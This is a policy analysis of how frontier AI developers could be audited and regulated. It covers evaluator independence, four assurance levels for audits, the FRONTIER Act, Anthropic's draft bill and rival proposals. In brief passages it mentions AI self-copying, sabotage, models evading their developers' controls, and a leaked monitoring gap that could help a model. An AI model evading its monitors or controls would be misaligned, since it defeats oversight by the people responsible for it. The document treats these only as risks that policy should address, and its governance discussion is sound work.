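Charitable grants let evaluators work without relying on their clients' money, but donors have views of their own. Much of the charitable money for AI safety has come from people connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members consider advanced AI one of the greatest dangers to humanity. An evaluator that relies on such donors might be tempted to find danger, just as one that relies on developers might be tempted to overlook it. The movement also has ties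 to some developers, and early investors in Anthropic were among the people connected with it, so an evaluator with the same background could be too trusting of those companies.

METR doesn't always raise the alarm in its published findings. Its verdicts on GPT-4's ability to copy itself and on Anthropic's monitoring were fairly reassuring. Funding may have more influence on which dangers evaluators study than on what they conclude. If most of them worry about the same few disasters, other harms may get less attention, however honest each report is. Having evaluators with different donors and interests would help more than a rule against any one group.

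### Who has the last word on the report?

Developers and evaluators usually negotiate a separate, confidential contract for each evaluation, and system cards sometimes don't name the evaluators. This secrecy makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept control over the findings. OpenAI has kept some control, since its published contract terms let it review and approve what its assessors publish.

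A company needs some chance to respond, because an evaluator may misunderstand an internal system or include details that would help a thief. Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors and provide missing evidence at fixed points in the process. The auditor would record the company's objections, so that readers of the final report could see what the company disputed and how the auditor responded. The auditor would also choose the tests and decide what counts as a failure. That is the best protection against the kind of bias Cochrane found, because the company could no longer get a good result by choosing what to test.

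Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors already do. Today, a refusal usually leaves a gap in the report that many readers won't notice. Under this rule, withholding a document could hurt the company as much as a bad result would.

### A small field in which people change sides

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating frontier AI at specialised non-profits and government institutes. METR had 21 to 50 employees and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. The AI Evaluator Forum, which evaluation organisations set up to agree on common standards, had eight founding members, all in the United States or Britain.

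The shortage gives the best evaluators some bargaining power, since a company that wants a respected name on its report has few to choose from. But the shortage also makes it easier for a company to say it couldn't find anyone suitable, which is one of the exceptions in Europe's Code of Practice. And if demand suddenly rises, new firms may win business by producing quick, cheap audits. Gujarat had plenty of certified auditors, and competition among them drove the price below the cost of doing the work.

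Some of the people who now check developers used to work for them. Miles Brundage helped write OpenAI's account of the GPT-2 release before he became the lead author of the auditing proposal. The British government's first testers also included people from the companies. Former employees know how a laboratory works and where problems are likely to be. They may also own shares in their old company, have friends there, or hope to return.

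Shares are a particular problem because many frontier AI experts hold them, and shares in a private company are hard to sell quickly. Brundage and colleagues would ban a lead auditor from directly holding shares in the company being audited and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. They also recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors.

A long cooling-off period could exclude too many qualified people. As a compromise, someone who had recently left a developer could do a narrow technical job on an audit without leading it. The former employee might still run the audit in practice while someone else held the title, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing. The case for all these rules rests mainly on experience in other industries. They seem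 worth adopting anyway, because disclosure takes little effort and a hidden shareholding could discredit a good audit.

### Four levels of assurance

Even an independent auditor may have seen too little to justify a confident conclusion. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, to show how far readers can rely on an audit. A higher level means that the auditor has checked more and taken less on trust, not that the model is safer. A thorough audit could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

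| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could conclude | What could still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Remote access to several versions of a model, and some internal information | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that are hard to draw out; practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
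| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Internal safety documents, samples of logs, records of computing use, and staff interviews | The company's own test results are reproducible, and it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, and the right to examine any system or decision | The company has not carried out any large training run in secret | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the auditor's monitoring |
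| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Records that reveal tampering, hardware checks, surprise inspections, and several separate audit teams | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it has tried hard to cheat | Completely new ways to evade the checks |

The levels are meant to prevent what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, where an auditor is right about one part of a company but readers draw the wrong conclusion about the whole. An AAL-1 audit of a public chatbot could be accurate but reveal nothing about a more dangerous research model used inside the company. Or the company may relax a model's filters for some customers after the auditor has tested it. At AAL-2, the auditor checks that customers get the same model that was audited. At AAL-3, the audit covers everything the company does unless there is a reason to exclude something.

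Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced ones. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year. The embedded assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI had some features of AAL-2, such as staff interviews and internal records, but were much shorter and narrower. AAL-3 and AAL-4 still depended on methods that nobody had fully developed. Brundage and colleagues suggested that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if companies, governments and donors invested soon.

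Brundage and colleagues intend AAL-4 for uses such as an agreement between the United States and China on basic safety standards, where each side would expect the other to cheat. For an ordinary commercial launch, an AAL-2 audit would already be a large improvement, because it could catch a company that reported only its most flattering test results. It would not reliably catch a company that was lying, and auditors ought to say so prominently in any AAL-2 report.

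The levels mainly deal with companies that might mislead their auditors. In Gujarat, though, the auditors themselves filed the false reports, and more access would not have helped because they could already measure the chimney emissions. Brundage and colleagues partly address this problem with independence rules that get stricter at each level. Auditors need cooling-off periods and income from a range of clients at AAL-2, and the company under audit may no longer pay them at AAL-3. A developer that wants the public to trust an audit at that level will therefore need someone else to fund it, and no such fund exists for frontier AI.

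## Should government take over the work or check it?

A public fund could pay the people who audit AI companies, but somebody would still have to decide how safe a model must be and who may block one that falls short. A government can take over testing models, setting the standard or blocking releases without taking over the other two. The American proposals of 2026 differ mainly in how they divide these powers among developers, private checkers and officials.

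### Five ways to divide the work

The lightest option leaves all three powers with developers and makes them publish what they do, roughly as California's law does. Bommasani and colleagues argue that publication draws on the industry's own expertise and gives customers and lawmakers better information. This is a good reason to start with disclosure, since officials who write a rule too early could fix the wrong test in law for years. But the California report treats disclosure as a first step, and also calls for independent checks and whistleblower protections. Parts of the industry would go no further than disclosure. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* described industry pushback against the auditing and data-sharing rules in a draft bill of June 2026.

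Illinois will require private audits from 2028, so someone other than the developer will check the developer's work. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that frontier developers engage at least one qualified independent evaluator and publish regular risk reports. Private firms can usually hire specialists faster than a government department and pay them more. But the developer still sets the standard and decides whether to release the model.

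In a July 2026 essay, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry standards body based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test advanced models before release. Elon Musk suggested that rivals, including three or four Chinese companies, test one another's models.

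Such a body could change its tests quickly, and no single developer could dismiss it for an unwelcome result. But FINRA's authority comes partly from government. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA and approves its rules. If membership in an AI body were voluntary, the most reckless developer could stay out, and the members could agree on a standard that suits them all unless a public agency supervised them.

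Another option is for the government to license private verifiers, set the standard they apply and keep the power to stop a model. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would do this. Fathom, which promotes independent verification, argues that rules fixed in law can't keep up with AI, while competing verifiers can keep improving their methods. King, of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, likes the bill because it doesn't write detailed technical standards into law. OpenAI also supports the bill, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

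The most ambitious option is for the government to do the testing. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a proposal by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. It would require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to the Energy Department for testing before putting them on the market. The department already runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, so it employs scientists who can work with secrets. In October 2026 Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles that also include a federal testing role, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

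A government could go further and station its own evaluators inside the companies. They would have access to secret information, would not depend on the company for their pay, and could watch models that the company never releases. The government would need far more evaluators than it now has. The Commerce Department's testing centre has a total budget of $10 million a year, which would pay for about 33 evaluators at $300,000 each and leave nothing for computing.

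### The argument for a public standard

*Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety* (2023), by Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues, made an early and influential case for public standards. Several of its co-authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. The paper argued that frontier models are unusually hard to regulate because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, nobody can reliably prevent the misuse of a deployed model, and those abilities can spread widely.

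The paper called self-regulation an important first step but argued that governments would have to do more. It proposed three building blocks: a process for setting standards; registration and reporting, so that officials could see what companies were building; and a way to make companies comply. It considered licensing frontier models as one option. The FRONTIER Act contains versions of all three building blocks.

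The accidents of 2026 support the point about unexpected abilities, but that point justifies caution whoever makes the rules. The case for a *public* standard also depends on who bears the risk. A developer that sets its own threshold decides how much danger strangers must accept, and those strangers have no vote and no share of the profit. Competition adds to the problem because some developers have made their pledges to pause conditional on what rivals do. A rule that binds every developer would remove that excuse, at least within one country.

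Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), together with groups such as Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, made this case in a September letter to Senate leaders. They asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. They cited the summer's accidents and argued that under voluntary disclosure, companies reveal only what they choose to. The accidents are good evidence that companies' own standards were inadequate, but much weaker evidence that officials would have chosen better ones, since government testers had not foreseen the Hugging Face break-in either.

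### How the FRONTIER Act would work

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026. In its July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their duties depend on their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years:

- All of them must publish a report with each new model and tell the government about serious incidents within 72 hours.
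- Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending must also publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year to check that they follow it.
- Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also retain a licensed verifier, which judges whether their framework and safeguards are good enough.

The last duty goes well beyond the Illinois law. The hypothetical developer with the multiple-choice virus quiz would pass an Illinois audit, but a licensed verifier could reject the quiz.

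The verifier would also see unredacted documents and review the company's internal use of its models. At least every six months, it would send its report to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't hold back a bad one. The company would then have 14 days to explain what it will fix, and the verifier would have seven days to judge whether that is enough. Casper and colleagues found that AI lacks a formal procedure like this for responding to outsiders' findings.

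The bill's definition of "safe enough" is flawed because it ignores whether a further precaution would be worth its cost. A developer must reduce catastrophic risk only until the model's total expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Suppose a model will bring society $5 billion in benefits and carries a 1% chance of a $50 billion disaster, an expected harm of $500 million. The model passes. But if a short delay would remove the danger and cost society $200 million, releasing the model immediately would leave society $300 million worse off in expectation than waiting.

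According to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article, the earlier draft had CAISI define acceptable risk with the White House science office, national security agencies and outside experts. Under the July text, officials would still shape the standard when they approve each verifier's methods.

A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary can then suspend the development, release or internal use of the model. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Breaking an order can cost $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully risks up to ten years in prison. The danger must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, a threshold the Hugging Face break-in would probably not have reached.

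The verification part would start slowly. Commerce would have 180 days to write the rules, and the yearly compliance audits would begin about a year after the bill became law. The largest developers would have up to a year after Commerce licensed the first suitable verifier to hire one, and the verifier's first report could take another six months. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027 and Commerce issued that licence at the end of the year, the first report might not arrive until mid-2029. A developer that released a flagship every eleven weeks, the gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, would release about a dozen between the bill becoming law and that report.

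The emergency powers have no such waiting period, so for perhaps two years the secretary could stop models with no licensed verifier to supply evidence.

### Anthropic's draft and the December bills

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill also uses private evaluators. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the main terms. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and could take payment from developers, provided the payment didn't depend on the results. They would report an imminent risk within 72 hours. The threshold of harm for blocking a model is about the same as in the FRONTIER Act, but the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

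Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects to three parts of the draft. First, evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. A legal expert he quotes expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits, which is very close to what happened in Gujarat. Second, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for safe models. Third, the department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block anything, and the court would give no special weight to the department's or the evaluators' views.

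The judge would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. According to a critic Hashim cites, the draft doesn't require the judge to consider the harm of *not* blocking the model. A court that carefully considers only the harms of a block will tend to decide against one. Hashim does credit the draft with better rules than FRONTIER's on company security, and with provisions on containment failures and automated AI research.

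Anthropic had a reason to want a judge involved, because the administration had used export controls to push two of its models off the market that June. A company spokesperson called the draft's contents "sensible policies". But safety advocates were furious, and Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company would rewrite part of the draft. Anthropic's head of federal affairs admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough".

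Hashim and colleagues describe three stronger proposals that Congress had by early December: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up an evaluation system, and the government could block dangerous models. FRONTIER remains the least prescriptive, while MONITOR goes furthest by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

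| | FRONTIER Act, July text | Anthropic's draft | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests or assesses | Developers test their models; licensed private verifiers assess the largest developers | Registered private evaluators, who certify themselves | An evaluation system under a new Commerce regulator | An evaluation system under a new Commerce regulator |
| Who sets the standard | Congress sets a general test; Commerce writes rules and approves verifiers' methods | Congress alone | The regulator, through that system | The regulator, through that system |
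| Who can block a model | Secretary of Commerce, by temporary order | A federal court, if Commerce asks | The regulator, by withholding approval | The government |
| State laws on frontier AI | Overrides rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Overrides them and stops states from suspending a model | Leaves stronger ones in place | Leaves stronger ones in place |
| Progress by early December 2026 | Revised version published | Under revision | New bill | Discussion draft |

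None of these proposals is law, so none has an effective date. House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but the full House had not voted on any of them by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Semafor reported that month that only a separate Senate bill had a real chance before 2027. Its sponsors are Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune. Cruz said it covers catastrophic biological or nuclear threats, which suggests a narrower law than any in the table.

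State law has been one of the main points of dispute. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticised the July text for overriding state safeguards and for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. The revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws. Even people who prefer a single national rule have reason to care about this change, because a weak federal law that cancelled the Illinois audit could leave the country with less checking than it has already agreed to.

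### Capture and political misuse

Companies can influence a regulator that depends on them for information, staff or money. An industry standards body is the most vulnerable to this influence because its members write the rules, but government agencies are vulnerable too. Senior FAA officials sometimes overruled the agency's own experts in ways that suited Boeing. The problem might be worse in frontier AI, because a regulator would have to recruit from a few hundred evaluators, many of whom once worked for a developer or might like to.

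Dividing the powers would help, because a company would then have to win over the verifiers, the officials who license them and the people who read the published reports. The July text does some of this. Verifiers would have to show that they are independent of the industry, and Congress's auditors would report every year on whether they are. But each developer would still choose its verifier. With little change to the bill, Commerce could assign verifiers instead, as Gujarat now does with its pollution auditors.

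A president could also abuse a veto in the opposite way, by using it to punish a company that criticised the government or to help a favoured rival. Under the July text, the secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, and until a final order followed, courts could review it only on constitutional grounds. Even a baseless order could do serious damage, because forty-five days is more than half of an eleven-week product cycle.

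However, the administration already influences releases without a formal veto, as it did with GPT-5.6, and companies currently have none of the protections the bill would give them. Under the bill, the secretary would have to tell Congress within three days, hold a hearing if the company asked for one, and publish any final order with reasons. The secretary could issue a second provisional order only if the facts were materially different.

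The bill would also make such orders the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. An official could still avoid this limit by citing a different reason, such as keeping a model away from foreigners. Anthropic's draft would require a court decision before any block, which would protect companies better but could leave a dangerous model running while the case is heard. A short emergency order with court review within days would address both dangers better than either text.

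### Slowness and false assurance

The complaint about slowness applies mostly to requiring approval before release. AISI's most thorough tests take several weeks, and a badly staffed office could take much longer. Waiting also has a safety drawback, because a model that helps attackers can also help defenders find and fix flaws first.

Licensed verifiers avoid most of this because they assess a company continuously and don't hold up each launch. The drawback is that a dangerous model could already be in use when the report arrives, since six months is long enough for two flagship releases. The July text partly addresses this by requiring a verifier to report within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. Delaying a launch by a few weeks seems reasonable for a model that may be far more dangerous than its predecessors, but less so for a small update.

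Any of these systems can be slow without funding. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the LessWrong forum, criticises the funding in the July text. The bill gives most of the work to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, but this official appears in the list of definitions and gets no budget. The bill's fees on developers would cover only the cost of running a register.

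False assurance is the harder objection. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's proposals for a federal law, warns that the proposals' most important requirements rely on methods that do not yet exist, including evaluations for severe risks and third-party audits. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) supports outside assessment but notes that it is hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Government approval could make false assurance worse, because customers who would doubt a company's claim might trust an official licence that rests on the same weak test.

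Supporters of licensing would reply that self-assessment relies on the same immature science and receives less scrutiny. Verifiers would also have to state the limits of their access and methods. Commerce could order a repeat assessment at any time and revoke the licence of a verifier whose methods had become outdated.

Fathom wants verifiers to be accountable for real-world outcomes, but this works poorly for rare disasters. If a careless verifier leaves a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, it has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one (0.99¹⁰). The July text also protects verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they were guilty of wilful misconduct that killed or seriously injured someone. Few small organisations would take the job without some protection, but with this much, a merely negligent verifier risks little more than its licence. Repeat assessments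 and tests on models with planted faults would catch carelessness much sooner than waiting for a disaster.

In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) also sensibly proposes investing in making biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out. That would reduce the damage when every tester has missed something.

### Secrets, small companies and open models

Outside checks give more people access to material worth stealing. A verifier who worked for several developers would know each one's weak points. Under the July text, state attorneys general could also ask for the assessment reports. A leaked description of a gap in a company's monitoring could help an attacker, or even a model that came across it.

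Much of this danger goes away if verifiers work on the company's premises and machines. The July text also lets developers impose reasonable security rules on verifiers, and it exempts their reports from freedom of information requests. The danger is a good reason to control who sees model weights and security details, but a poor reason to hide thresholds or conclusions.

Fixed compliance costs burden small companies more than large ones, and large ones might welcome rules that keep competitors out. The sponsors respond by concentrating on what Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, calls "the handful of companies" at the top (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The thresholds in the July text are high enough that a typical start-up would have no obligations under it.

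The thresholds may be too generous. A company must exceed both the revenue and the spending thresholds to be covered, so one that spent $20 billion on a powerful model but had sold almost nothing would avoid both the audit and the verifier. Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if better methods made it possible to train a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, Congress would have to change the law.

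Open models are a harder case because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards. A regulator would have to judge an open model almost as if it had none. GPT-6 Astra could not pass such a test, so an approval system like MONITOR's could amount to a ban on open models of that strength. Such a ban would concentrate power in the way Mistral fears.

The same fact is also the best argument for checking open models before release, because an emergency order can't recall copies people have already downloaded. Under the July text, publishing a model's weights can count as a substantial change that calls for a new risk assessment, which seems reasonable. The best open models are months behind the best closed ones, so a regulator would usually know from the closed models which abilities to worry about, and could leave the great majority of open models alone. But an American rule would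 do little about weights a foreign company publishes abroad.

### The six stages compared

Most of these objections apply to some stages of risk analysis much more than to others. Political misuse is mainly a danger when someone decides on a release, for example, while leaks matter most when outsiders examine a company's safeguards and monitors. Rubio-Licht quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who warns that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour on their own. She wants measurement standards, a duty to fix what testers find and a clear division of responsibilities. The division could differ from stage to stage:

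| Stage | Case for leaving it with the developer | Case for an outside check | Case for moving it to a public body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the harms | It sees new abilities first, often during training | Specialists notice harms the company overlooks or would rather not study | Officials know secrets about attackers and can set a minimum list for everyone |
| Testing capabilities | It has the best access and can test unfinished models | Different methods reveal scores that are too high or too low | One body can give competing models the same test |
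| Setting thresholds | It can update them quickly as tests go out of date | An auditor can show that the company moved a threshold after seeing the results | Strangers bear most of the harm, and a common threshold stops companies from using rivals as an excuse |
| Testing safeguards | It knows how they work and can repair them within hours | Fresh attackers find gaps that staff miss | Officials can demand a minimum strength, though they could hardly test every update |
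| Judging the remaining risk and deciding on release | It has the most evidence and knows what a delay would cost | A reviewer can expose weak reasoning before the launch | Only a government can make every company wait, but it could misuse that power |
| Monitoring the model in use | It alone can watch all use as it happens and switch the model off | Embedded evaluators can attack the monitors and search for incidents | Reports from every company reveal common problems, and the law can punish late disclosure |
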